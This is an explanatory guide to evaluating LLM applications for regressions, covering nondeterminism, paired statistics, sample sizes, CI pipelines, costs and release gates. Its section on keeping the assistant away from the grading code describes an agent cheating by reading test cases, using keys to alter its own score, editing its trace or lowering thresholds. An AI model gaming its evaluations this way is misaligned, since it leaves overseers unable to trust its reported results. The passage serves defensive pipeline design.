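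### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, so the same question should always get the same answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

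The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the batch size. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

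Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The routines were slower in a separate speed test, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short texts, although the researchers had done little to optimise them. Teams can use the routines if they run an open model on their own servers, but not if they call a provider's model, because they have no control over the provider's arithmetic.

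Some current models no longer offer temperature zero. Even on those that do, batching can change the outputs, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the processors can too. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference early in a long chain of reasoning can change what follows.

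Perfect repeatability would help a developer reproduce a fault, but it wouldn't answer the retailer's question. The candidate has a different prompt, so its answers would still differ from the baseline's in ways unrelated to quality.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In its example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at the normal temperature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, the variance of a single score is 1/4 at both the normal temperature and zero. At the normal temperature, two thirds of that variance comes from the model varying its answers to the same question, so averaging several answers per question can reduce it. At zero, the model always gets right the questions it usually got right before, and all the variance comes from the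 choice of questions, so averaging doesn't help. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. The retailer should test its assistant at the temperature customers will get.

### The standard error of a pass rate and of a difference

The standard error measures how far a score would typically land from its true value if the team repeated the whole test with new cases. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent cases, Miller gives

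SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The baseline's 78% has a standard error of 2.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 72% to 84%. The candidate's interval is about 70% to 82%.

Treating these as two unrelated scores gives a standard error of 4.2 points for the difference, and an interval from −10.2 to +6.2. That is needlessly wide, because both versions answered the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and its difficulty cancels when the team subtracts one verdict from the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference case by case. If *b* cases broke and *f* were fixed, the standard error of the paired difference is

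SE = √(*b* + *f* − (*b* − *f*)² / *n*) / *n*.

With 12 broken and eight fixed, it is 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the change is about −6.4 to +2.4 points.

An exact McNemar test checks for a difference using only the 20 verdicts that changed. If the edit made no difference, each verdict would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 12 to eight or more unevenly about half the time, so the *p*-value is 0.50. The retailer has no real evidence that the edit made the assistant worse, but it can't conclude that the edit is safe either, since the interval includes a drop of six points.

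The total number of changed verdicts matters, as well as the difference between the number broken and the number fixed. If 24 cases had broken and 20 had been fixed, the drop would still be two points, but the interval would run from −8.5 to +4.5. If four had broken and none had been fixed, the formula would be unreliable, because it uses an approximation that fails when so few verdicts change. It would give an interval of −3.9 to −0.1, which excludes zero and suggests a regression. The exact *p*-value is 0.125, because if breaks and fixes were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight.

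Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulated tests. With 100 questions, the ordinary formula's 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time. With very few questions, the intervals can be far too narrow. If the assistant passes all 20 of the retailer's damaged-battery cases, the formula gives a pass rate of 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single pass rate, runs from 84% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval has almost the same lower limit.

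These comparisons don't require new statistics, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, implements only methods that are decades old. Even so, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as the reported one.

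### How many cases the retailer needs

A team can estimate in advance how many cases it needs to detect a given drop. The usual target is 80% power, which means detecting a real drop of that size four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. In simplified form, Miller's formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²,

where δ is the drop and *v* is the variance of the case-by-case difference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *v* is close to the share of verdicts that change. In the retailer's comparison, that share is 10%.

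At that rate, detecting a two-point drop takes about 1,950 cases, and a five-point drop takes about 300. With its 200 cases, the retailer would detect a two-point drop only about one time in seven, and could reliably detect only drops of about six points or more.

The main obstacle to judging 1,950 answers from each version is the returns specialist's time. She would have to check 1,750 more cases, which would take about 22 weeks at 80 a week. The judging itself would cost about $35 with GPT-6 Sol.

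The estimate is probably optimistic for a change of model. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that *v* was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.17 for a pass rate of 78%. The retailer would then need about 3,400 cases to detect a two-point drop and 540 for a five-point drop. Changing only the prompt may change fewer verdicts, but a team should measure the rate on its own application.

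### When to repeat cases and when to add new ones

The retailer could also run each of its 200 cases several times and average the verdicts. Wang found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduced this to eight points, and pairing with averaging to between two and four. All of Wang's tests had definite right answers, so the relative size of the two sources of noise may be different when a judge grades prose.

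The retailer can estimate both sources of variance from its null test. Two runs of the baseline disagreed on 7% of cases, while the baseline and candidate disagreed on 10%. If the candidate's answers vary as much as the baseline's, rerunning contributes a variance of about 0.07, and differences in how the edit affects each case contribute about 0.03. Repeating the runs can reduce only the variance from rerunning.

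| Test | Answers per version | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, once each | 200 | ±4.4 points |
| 200 cases, five times each | 1,000 | ±2.9 points |
| 200 cases, unlimited repeats | Unlimited | ±2.4 points |
| 1,000 cases, once each | 1,000 | ±2.0 points |

For the same number of answers, new cases are never worse than repeats on average, because they reduce both the variation between cases and the variation between runs of the same case. They also cover situations that the old cases miss. Repeats are useful when good cases are scarce, since rerunning a case takes none of the specialist's time. Repeats stop being worthwhile once most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of cases.

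The assistant should write a new answer for each repeat. If the judge regrades the same answer, averaging reduces the judge's variation but not the assistant's. The team also has to average the verdicts for each case before calculating the standard error. Treating five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent cases would give a margin of error of ±2.0 points instead of the correct ±2.9.

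### Related cases

Different cases can repeat one another too. Suppose the retailer's 200 cases consisted of 40 situations, each worded five ways. A version that mishandles opened headphones will probably fail several of the five wordings, so they contain less information than five unrelated cases. The standard adjustment multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases from each source and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. If ρ is 0.5 for the paired differences, the variance triples. The 200 cases would be worth about 67 independent ones, and the retailer's margin would grow from ±4.4 to ±7.6 points.

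The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage, the standard error of one model's score tripled.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a small model's score varied across sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

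Some groups are less closely related. In a benchmark of coding tasks from 12 software projects, tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects gave the same precision as about 26 random tasks.

When there are only a few sources, it's hard to estimate reliably from the test set how much they differ. In Qiu's maths example, resampling whole templates raised coverage from 51% to 85%, still short of 95%. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same kind of test. The retailer could use a few past comparisons between versions, and should report both the number of situations it tested (40) and the number of cases (200).

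### Passing once and passing every time

Two assistants can have the same pass rate but very different reliability. Suppose one always passes the same 78% of cases and always fails the rest, while another has a 78% chance of passing any case on any run. The difference doesn't show in a single run. If the test requires three passes in a row, the first assistant still scores 78%, but the second scores 47%. If one pass in three attempts is enough, the second scores 99%.

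The right measure depends on the consequences of a failure. A customer usually asks once, so the average pass rate describes the typical experience. A developer whose coding assistant can retry until the tests pass may care whether at least one attempt succeeds. For advice about swollen batteries, the retailer needs the assistant to be right every time.

Chrome for Developers recommends reporting a stability rate for each case, such as 80% for an output that passes eight times out of ten. This helps find unreliable cases hidden by a good average, but ten runs can't establish that a failure is rare. An assistant that gave dangerous advice 26% of the time would still pass all ten runs about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the failure rate on one question is below 1%, the team would need about 300 passes without a failure, and the result would apply only to that wording of the question.

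### False alarms from many metrics

The retailer might track four criteria for each of five product groups, which makes 20 metrics. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, a harmless edit will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers the figure.

The Holm-Bonferroni method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The pipeline sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If it is lower, the pipeline compares the next one with 0.05/19, and so on until one isn't low enough. The stricter thresholds reduce sensitivity, so if only one metric has really fallen, detecting the drop at the 0.0025 level takes nearly twice as many cases as at 0.05.

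A small team can lose less sensitivity by choosing one or two metrics in advance to decide whether a change is a regression. The specialist can use the other metrics to choose which answers to read. For example, if the score for opened items falls sharply, she can read those answers whether or not the change counts as a regression.

The method also doesn't cover repeated testing over time. A team that tests 20 harmless changes a month at the 5% level should still expect about one false alarm a month.

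Developers can miss a real regression by rerunning a failed evaluation until it passes. If a single run catches a certain regression 80% of the time, accepting a pass from any of three independent runs reduces that to 51%. The team should decide beforehand how many repeats to allow and combine the results of all the runs.

### Stopping a test early

Some agent runs cost several dollars each, so a team may want to stop testing once the answer is clear. But repeatedly checking an ordinary *p*-value as results arrive raises the false alarm rate. If a developer checks after every 20 cases in a 200-case test and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05, a harmless change will cause a false alarm about 19% of the time.

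A sequential test allows for the repeated looks. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in the 1940s. Suppose the team wants to distinguish an agent that passes 90% of the time from one that passes 80%. After each run, the test updates a running total:

Λ = sum of log(probability of the result at 80% / probability of the result at 90%).

Each pass lowers Λ by 0.12 and each failure raises it by 0.69. With a 5% chance of failing an agent whose true pass rate is 90% and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate is 80%, the test passes the agent when Λ reaches −2.25 and fails it when Λ reaches 2.89. Twenty straight passes or five straight failures are enough to end the test. On average, the test takes about 54 runs if the true rate is 80% or 90%, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length. If the true rate is 85%, it takes nearly 80, so the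 team needs a maximum number of runs and a rule for tests that reach it.

A team that uses such a test on varied cases should run the cases in random order. If the easy questions come first, the test could pass a candidate before reaching the hard ones.

### AgentAssay and the inconclusive verdict

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing tool for agents that combines several of these methods. The tool runs each scenario repeatedly and computes a 95% Wilson interval for the agent's pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, 45 passes in 50 runs are inconclusive because the interval extends down to 79%. The same 90% pass rate over 200 runs is just enough to pass.

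A similar rule applies when comparing a candidate with an earlier version. The candidate fails if its drop in performance is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has set. It passes if the drop isn't significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop that mattered. Any other result is inconclusive and goes to a person. A fail on any scenario blocks the release. Bhardwaj applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction across scenarios.

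The third verdict fits the retailer's result well, because a pass would hide the possible six-point drop and a fail would treat ordinary variation as a fault. But Bhardwaj's tool uses unpaired tests, which suit repeated runs of one scenario because there is no reason to match one run with another. On the retailer's 200 different cases, an unpaired test would detect a five-point drop only about a third of the time. The retailer should keep the three verdicts but use a paired test.

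Bhardwaj's experiments covered five models and three kinds of agent, with 7,605 runs that cost $227. The sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100. But every run in that comparison passed, so 22 was roughly the number of consecutive passes the test required. An agent that sometimes failed would usually need more runs. Bhardwaj's worked example for a 90% threshold also understates the number of runs needed. It gives an average of 34 when an agent's pass rate has fallen to 80%, while the formula in the same paper gives about 54.

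The most sensitive method in *AgentAssay* compares agents' behaviour rather than their pass rates. It turns each trace into a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers describing things such as which tools the agent used, how long its output was and what the run cost. A statistical test, Hotelling's *T*², then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. Bhardwaj reports that this had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour (79% elsewhere in the paper), while pass-or-fail testing had none. Since all the agents kept passing and Bhardwaj had introduced no deliberate faults, these figures don't show how often the method would catch a real regression. The paper also reports a version that analyses stored traces and so needs no new runs, but a new candidate has no traces until it has been run.

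Changed behaviour can also be an improvement. The retailer edited its prompt to shorten its answers, and the fingerprint includes output length, so the test should flag the edit because it worked. The method is more useful when nobody meant to change anything. If the assistant's fingerprint shifts overnight while the prompt and code stay the same, the provider may have altered the model, and someone should read some traces before customers complain.

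## Running evaluations on every change

In ordinary CI, the tests run when someone edits the code. An LLM application's behaviour can also change when nobody edits its code, so its pipeline needs more triggers. For example, the team can notice an overnight shift in the assistant's behaviour only if the pipeline runs every night. The team also has to decide how much testing to run for each trigger.

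### What starts a run

Langfuse's *LLM regression testing* recommends running evaluations whenever someone changes the prompt, the model, the retrieval step or the tools. A retrieval change might be a new way of splitting documents into passages, and a tool change can be as small as rewording the tool's description for the model. GitHub's *Measuring what matters* describes an automated pipeline for testing the server that gives language models access to GitHub's tools.

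Some of these changes never go through a pull request. In Langfuse's software, an application can fetch whichever prompt carries the label "production", so anyone who can move the label can give customers a new prompt without touching the code. Langfuse suggests labelling the new prompt "staging", evaluating it and moving the "production" label to it only if it passes. Similarly, if the retailer's returns team uploads a new policy page, the assistant's answers may change the same day, so the job that rebuilds the search index should also start an evaluation run.

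Testing a new judge prompt or judge model takes fewer model calls than testing a change to the assistant, because the pipeline doesn't need to generate new answers. The new judge can grade the baseline's saved answers and the human-labelled ones.

Evaluations also need to run on a schedule to catch changes that nobody on the team made. OpenAI, for instance, redirects some model names ending in "-latest" to newer models as they come out. GitHub runs its tests against its production models every day and investigates when scores fall. The retailer can test both the version customers use and the version with the latest merged changes each night. If both get worse on the same night, the provider is a likely cause. If only the merged version gets worse, the developers should look at what they merged that day.

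### What to record

When a score drops, a developer needs to know what else changed. Chrome for Developers recommends giving each prompt a version number and storing its hash, a short code computed from the text, because prompts are long and may differ by only a few words. Dropbox also records the exact version of its retriever. Langfuse's CI tool records the code version, the branch and who started each run, and it can use the evaluation set as it stood on a particular date.

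The retailer should add the search index version, the tool descriptions and the date given to the assistant. The right answer to a test case about headphones bought on 1 March differs between 20 March and 20 April, so the pipeline has to give the assistant a fixed date.

Even with all of this, a rerun won't reproduce the same answers word for word, so the team should keep the answers, traces and verdicts as well as the settings. If someone later finds a fault in the judge, the team can regrade the original answers.

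### Stages

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) assigns different tests to different points in development. Unit tests run on every code change and cover the parts that code controls, such as assembling the prompt, ranking documents and filtering replies. Batches of test cases then check the development and staging versions (staging is a private copy of the live system) for factual errors, policy violations, privacy leaks and bias. Longer scenarios run before release, sometimes with a small pilot or a shadow deployment, in which the new version processes real requests but users don't see its answers.

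Langfuse suggests between a few dozen and a few hundred cases for each pull request, with the full set running nightly or before a release. With fewer than about 20 cases, a single unlucky answer moves the pass rate by five points or more. The retailer holds back 60 of its 200 cases, so a pull request can run the other 140. Its whole plan might look like this:

```
START A RUN WHEN
  a pull request changes code, prompts, retrieval, tools or the judge
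  someone moves a prompt label or rebuilds the search index
  the clock reaches 02:00
  someone proposes a release

PULL REQUEST
  run unit tests; stop if any fail
  cases:    140 open cases
  answers:  candidate, 1 new per case; baseline, saved
  report:   every case whose verdict changed

NIGHTLY
  cases:    140 open cases, plus simulated conversations
  answers:  released and merged versions, 1 new per case
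  report:   change from previous nights

BEFORE RELEASE
  cases:    all 200, including the 60 held out
  answers:  both versions, 5 new per case
  report:   totals only for the held-out cases
  people:   specialist labels a random sample, versions hidden

EVERY RUN
  grade with code checks first, then the judge
  retry failed calls, then record ERROR
  save settings, answers, traces and verdicts
```

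The plan leaves out the rules for releasing or rejecting a version.

### Dropbox's pipeline

Kulkarni and colleagues described the fullest published example of evaluating every change in October 2025. Their application, Dropbox Dash, answers questions from a company's files and connected services. A change to how it interprets a question, finds and ranks documents, or writes the answer can affect the result, and problems used to get through staging to users. The team decided to test every change to a prompt, retrieval setting or model as it would test code.

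Opening a pull request starts a run of about 150 queries, which returns results in under ten minutes. The engineers chose the queries to cover critical situations, including several document sources, questions the files don't answer and non-English questions. After a merge, the pipeline runs the full suite with quick checks of speed and cost. Kulkarni and colleagues write that a bad result at this stage blocks the merge, but the merge has already happened by then, so it presumably blocks deployment.

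Dropbox treats its measurements in three ways:

| Type | Examples | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no requirement | The answer has citations | The change can't go forward |
| Numeric limit | Source F1 of at least 0.85; 95% of answers within five seconds | The change can't be deployed |
| Rubric score | Tone, formatting, quality of the writing | The team watches the score over time |

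Source F1 is the F1 score for the documents that the system retrieved.

Large changes, such as replacing the search engine, also get a wider test before they reach staging. This test sends hundreds of requests in parallel and compares the results with those of the last accepted version. If correctness or retrieval quality drops too far, engineers can sort the traces by prompt version, model settings or retrieval quality to find the step that changed. Staging uses larger and more varied test sets, with stricter limits. For risky experiments, developers can compare versions in a separate area without affecting live users.

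After release, the pipeline samples real queries and grades them with the same measures in the background, so users don't wait longer for their answers. Dashboards show medians over the past hour, six hours and day, and an alert can lead to a rollback to the previous version. Engineers check the judges by reviewing part of the regression suite for each release. They also label a sample of outputs every few weeks to see whether a judge has drifted.

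Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many regressions came from prompt edits. Changing one word could badly damage citation accuracy. They report that the pipeline now catches regressions at the pull request, when they used to reach staging. But this is the company's own account, and it doesn't include how many regressions the pipeline missed or how often it blocked a harmless change.

A run of 150 queries should catch missing citations much more easily than a general decline in quality. If an edit removes the citations from 2% of answers, the run has about a 95% chance of including at least one such answer, which code can spot. But if verdicts on quality changed as often as they did for the returns assistant, 150 paired cases could reliably detect only drops of about seven points or more. Dropbox's rule of blocking on missing citations but only logging tone fits this difference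 well.

### Running only part of the set

In ordinary CI, a tool can often work out which tests depend on the edited code and run only those. A prompt edit could affect any test case, so a team that wants a shorter run has to choose its cases some other way. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares several ways to choose them, using an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions written by company analysts, and an automated grader marks each answer pass or fail. One run takes about three hours.

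The comparison used the records of 574 past runs over 52 days. The first 287 were used to set up each method, and the other 287 to test how closely it could reproduce the score of a full run from fewer questions.

The simplest method was to draw questions at random. Another reused the usual result for any question that had nearly always passed or nearly always failed over the previous week, and ran only the rest.

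The other methods estimated how hard each question was. The basic version, called the Rasch model, gives each run an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and predicts

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A run has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the run's ability, and a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier. To build a difficulty-stratified subset of 100 questions, She and Lin sorted all 519 by difficulty, cut the list into 100 groups of about five and took the middle question from each. The subset therefore has the same mix of easy and hard questions as the full benchmark, and every later run uses it unchanged.

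Adaptive testing chooses questions during the run. After each verdict, it updates its estimate of the run's ability and picks the question whose chance of a pass is closest to 50%, because that verdict will improve the estimate most. These questions aren't typical of the benchmark, so the method predicts the results for the questions it didn't ask. A more complex version estimates several abilities for each run, since an agent might get better at one kind of question and worse at another.

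The errors below are average distances from the full run's pass rate, in percentage points:

| Method | About 100 questions | About 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Reused verdicts | 7.36 | 4.62 |
| Difficulty-stratified subset | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Reusing verdicts was clearly the worst way to estimate the score. At its loosest setting, a question that had passed 70% of the time counted as a certain pass. This rounding probably pushed most scores in the same direction, which would explain why the method still put the runs in nearly the right order. But even if its scores could be corrected, the method is a poor choice for regression testing. It assumes that a question that has passed every day for a week still passes, when that is the kind of question the team would most want to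 protect.

Although adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate, She and Lin deployed the stratified subsets. An adaptive test has to wait for each verdict before choosing the next question, but their evaluation system was designed to run questions in parallel. With a fixed subset, developers also know the workload in advance and can compare two versions question by question. Users can choose 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions. The subsets needed few past runs. One built from a single day's 14 runs had an error of 1.41 points at 200 questions, almost the same as the error of one built from four weeks of runs. On five other agents, the original subset had an error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions, although the improvement varied by agent.

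The study didn't measure whether any of these methods catches regressions. The errors it reports are for estimating one run's score from a subset, whereas a release check needs the difference between two versions' scores. Some of a subset's error should cancel when both versions answer the same questions, but She and Lin don't report how much.

A subset can also miss a small, concentrated fault. Suppose an edit breaks six of the 519 questions, all about the same database. A random sample of 100 questions would omit all six about 27% of the time. A new random sample might catch the fault the next day, but a fixed subset without those six questions would miss it on every run. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark periodically and choosing a new subset after major changes to the agent.

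A team that needs a subset should always include its safety cases and choose the rest by difficulty within each topic. The retailer can postpone choosing one, because its test cases take seconds.

### The cost and time of one run

Suppose the assistant uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the judge uses GPT-6.2 Sol. Both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* and developer Simon Willison's November 2026 post, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. If the assistant reads 3,000 tokens and writes 400, including any hidden reasoning, each answer costs one cent. A verdict with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens still costs 0.9 cents. The retailer now has three judge criteria (deadlines, missing conditions and promised exceptions) and makes a separate call for each.

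Evaluating a pull request therefore requires 140 answers, which cost $1.40, and 420 verdicts, which cost $3.78, for a total of $5.18. With the cheaper GPT-6 Luna as the judge, the total would be $1.59.

If each answer takes eight seconds and each verdict five, the run would take 54 minutes making one call at a time. If the provider allows 20 calls at once, it would take about three minutes, well within Fowler's ten-minute limit.

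| Run | Answers | Verdicts | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | 140 | 420 | $5.18 | 3 minutes |
| Nightly, at batch prices | 280 | 840 | $5.18 | Overnight |
| Before release | 2,000 | 6,000 | $74 | 38 minutes |

The nightly run costs no more than the run on a pull request, even though it includes twice as many answers, because both providers charge half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate response. Simulated conversations would add to the nightly cost. Submitting the release run as a batch would cut its cost to $37.

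Sixty pull request runs a month would cost about $310. The returns specialist's time is a much tighter limit than the budget. In the 200-case comparison, 20 verdicts changed, and reading both answers for each takes her about an hour, half of her weekly review time. Developers will have to read most of the changed cases themselves and save the specialist's time for proposed releases and for answers they can't settle from the policy.

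### What to cache

Providers offer a form of caching that doesn't affect the test, because the model still writes a new answer each time. When many requests begin with the same text, such as the assistant's instructions, the provider can store its processing of that text and charge less to reuse it. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, reused text costs a twentieth of the normal input price.

The saving matters most for agents, which reread a growing record of their work at every step. An agent that makes 20 calls and reads an average of 20,000 tokens each time uses 400,000 input tokens on one test case, which cost 80 cents. If each call only adds to the end of the record, caching could cut the cost to about 14 cents.

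The pipeline can also save the baseline's answers and verdicts, so that each pull request requires running and judging only the candidate. It should reuse an answer only if the test case, prompt, model, search index, tools and settings are all unchanged, and a verdict only if the judge is unchanged as well. The result of a code check is safe to reuse on identical text because it will always be the same.

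Three runs need new answers even when nothing in that list has changed:

- **The nightly run on the released version.** If the provider has silently altered the model, the settings will look the same, and a cache would return yesterday's answers and hide the change.
- **Repeated runs of one case.** With a cache, five repeats would be five copies of one answer, and an unreliable assistant would look perfectly stable.
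- **The final comparison before release.** If the baseline's answers are a month old, the comparison could blame the developer's edit for a change that the provider made in between.

The pipeline also shouldn't save errors. If it stores a timeout as the result for a case, that case will appear broken on every later run.

### Keeping the assistant away from the grading code

In Langfuse's example, one script runs both the assistant and the judge. The function that calls the assistant receives the whole test case, and the same process holds the keys to the model provider and the database of scores. This is reasonable for a chatbot, because the script sends the model only the question. But an agent that can open files or run commands could use the test case to cheat, or use the keys to alter its own score. It could do this while looking for a way to finish the task, without planning to deceive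 the team.

The pipeline should therefore start each case in a separate, temporary environment containing the assistant, a fresh test database and the customer's message. The assistant gets its own access keys with limited permissions. When it finishes, the pipeline copies out the reply and the final state of the database, then shuts the environment down. A separate process, which has the expected results, then grades them. The tools, rather than the assistant, should record which calls the assistant made, since an assistant that can edit its own trace could pass the identity verification check without verifying the customer's identity.

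Separation also protects against ordinary accidents. If the assistant crashes, the grader keeps running and can record what happened. A stand-in for the payment service keeps 140 test refunds from reaching real bank accounts.

Pull requests need a similar limit. Langfuse's example takes the grading script from the branch under test, so a developer could change the prompt and lower the passing threshold in the same pull request. A coding agent told to make the tests pass might do the same. The pipeline should take the judge, test cases and thresholds from the version the team has approved, and any change to them should have its own pull request and reviewer.

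## Turning results into a release decision

The retailer's new prompt scored two points below the old one. Whether customers get its shorter answers now depends on the gate, and the common rules disagree about the result:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate scores at least 75% | 76% | Release |
| The candidate scores at least as well as the baseline | 76% against 78% | Reject |
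| The drop isn't statistically significant | *p* = 0.50 | Release |
| The drop is smaller than 5 points, with 95% confidence | −6.4 to +2.4 points | Hold |

### How the rules differ

An absolute threshold is the easiest rule to explain, and the team doesn't have to run the baseline. Langfuse's example script fails a pull request if the average faithfulness score is below 0.8. But an application can lose a little quality at every release and still pass. In Maiorano's study of a marketing assistant, the 95th-percentile response time (the time within which 95% of answers arrive) rose from 8.0 seconds in the third test run to 14.6 in the 36th without exceeding the 15-second limit. Maiorano attributes the rise to a larger and harder test set, but a real slowdown of the same size would also have passed.

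Requiring the candidate to match the baseline's score prevents a slow decline. But an equally good version scores lower by chance nearly half the time, so the team would reject almost half of its harmless edits.

Blocking only significant drops avoids most of those false alarms, but it lets teams pass more easily by testing less. If the retailer cut its set to 50 cases, only about five verdicts would change. Even if all five got worse, the *p*-value would be 0.06, so the team could release almost anything.

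The 5-point rule puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. They use it when a new drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects, and only needs to be about as effective as the old one. Similarly, the retailer's edit has the benefit of shorter answers, and the team only needs to check that accuracy hasn't fallen much.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, write the two statistical rules in a form that makes the difference clear. If *d* is the measured change, SE its standard error and *m* the margin, the team releases the candidate when

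no detected harm: *d* + 1.645 × SE ≥ −*m*

non-inferiority: *d* − 1.645 × SE ≥ −*m*.

A noisier test has a larger standard error, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the non-inferiority condition harder. In their example, the true drop is 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. A team that blocks a release only when it detects harm would release this version 56% of the time, while a team that requires non-inferiority would release it less than 0.1% of the time. Their one-sided limit is slightly more lenient than the interval in the retailer's table, but it still reaches −5.7 points, so the candidate stays on hold.

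Requiring non-inferiority means the team will hold back many good versions. With 200 cases, of which 10% change verdict, the retailer would hold back a candidate exactly as good as the baseline about four times in ten. It would need about 310 cases to release such a candidate 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small public dataset of digits. It kept the old model in every run because there was too little data, even in a follow-up where the new models were more accurate on average.

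The retailer's planned pre-release test, with five answers per case, would narrow the margin of error to about ±2.9 points. If the drop stayed at two points, the interval would extend down to −4.9 points and the candidate would barely pass. The interval is valid only if the judge treats long and short answers alike, and the retailer can check that only with human labels.

A gate can also use the estimated probability that the candidate is worse. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) tested this approach in simulations where the true answer was known. At one setting, the gate promoted a truly worse version in 30% to 44% of trials, and it blocked an unchanged version or sent it to a person in 17% to 39%. Requiring human review at a lower probability caught more regressions. The gate didn't pair the two versions' results, which made it somewhat less precise.

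### Choosing thresholds and margins

A sensible threshold allows for the baseline's normal variation between runs. In the retailer's null test, two runs of the baseline disagreed on 7% of cases, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in its score when the cases stay the same. Setting the threshold two standard deviations below the baseline's 78% puts it at roughly 75%. An unchanged assistant would miss that threshold about once in 100 runs, but a candidate that was truly three points worse would still pass more than half the time. The threshold therefore suits a quick check on a pull request better than a final release decision.

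The retailer can't work out from past runs how large a drop to accept, so it helps to convert points into bad answers. The assistant gives about 5,000 answers a week, so a 5-point drop means about 250 more bad ones. The returns manager may decide that shorter answers justify only 50 more. The margin would then be one point, and the retailer would need about 7,800 cases to have a good chance of passing an equally good candidate. With fewer cases, the manager would have to accept a wider margin or rely on a gradual release to catch small drops.

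The strictness of the gate should depend on the cost of each mistake. If *P* is the probability that a candidate is unacceptable, *R* the cost of releasing an unacceptable one and *H* the cost of holding an acceptable one, releasing is cheaper on average when

*P* < *H* / (*H* + *R*).

Suppose a bad release costs the retailer $2,000 in staff time before anyone notices, and delaying a good edit by a week costs $100. The retailer should release only if *P* is below about 5%. Based on its results, and assuming it had no prior reason to expect any particular change, the chance of a drop of more than five points is about 9%, so it should hold the release. If the delay cost $400, the limit would be 17% and it should release. For advice about swollen batteries, *R* is so large that the limit is close to zero.

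Zhang and colleagues fix the margins before anyone sees the final results. Otherwise, a developer who saw an interval ending at −6.4 could set the margin at seven points so that the result falls within it.

Margins also allow a slow decline. Four releases that each lose two points could all pass a test with a 5-point margin and together lose eight. The retailer should occasionally compare the candidate with a version from several months ago as well as with the current one.

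### Failures that an average hides

Suppose 40 of the retailer's 200 cases concern opened items:

| Cases | Baseline passes | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Opened items (40) | 30 (75%) | 24 (60%) |
| Everything else (160) | 126 (79%) | 128 (80%) |
| All (200) | 156 (78%) | 152 (76%) |

The edit made the assistant slightly better on most questions and much worse on opened items. A team that looked only at the bottom row would see a two-point drop.

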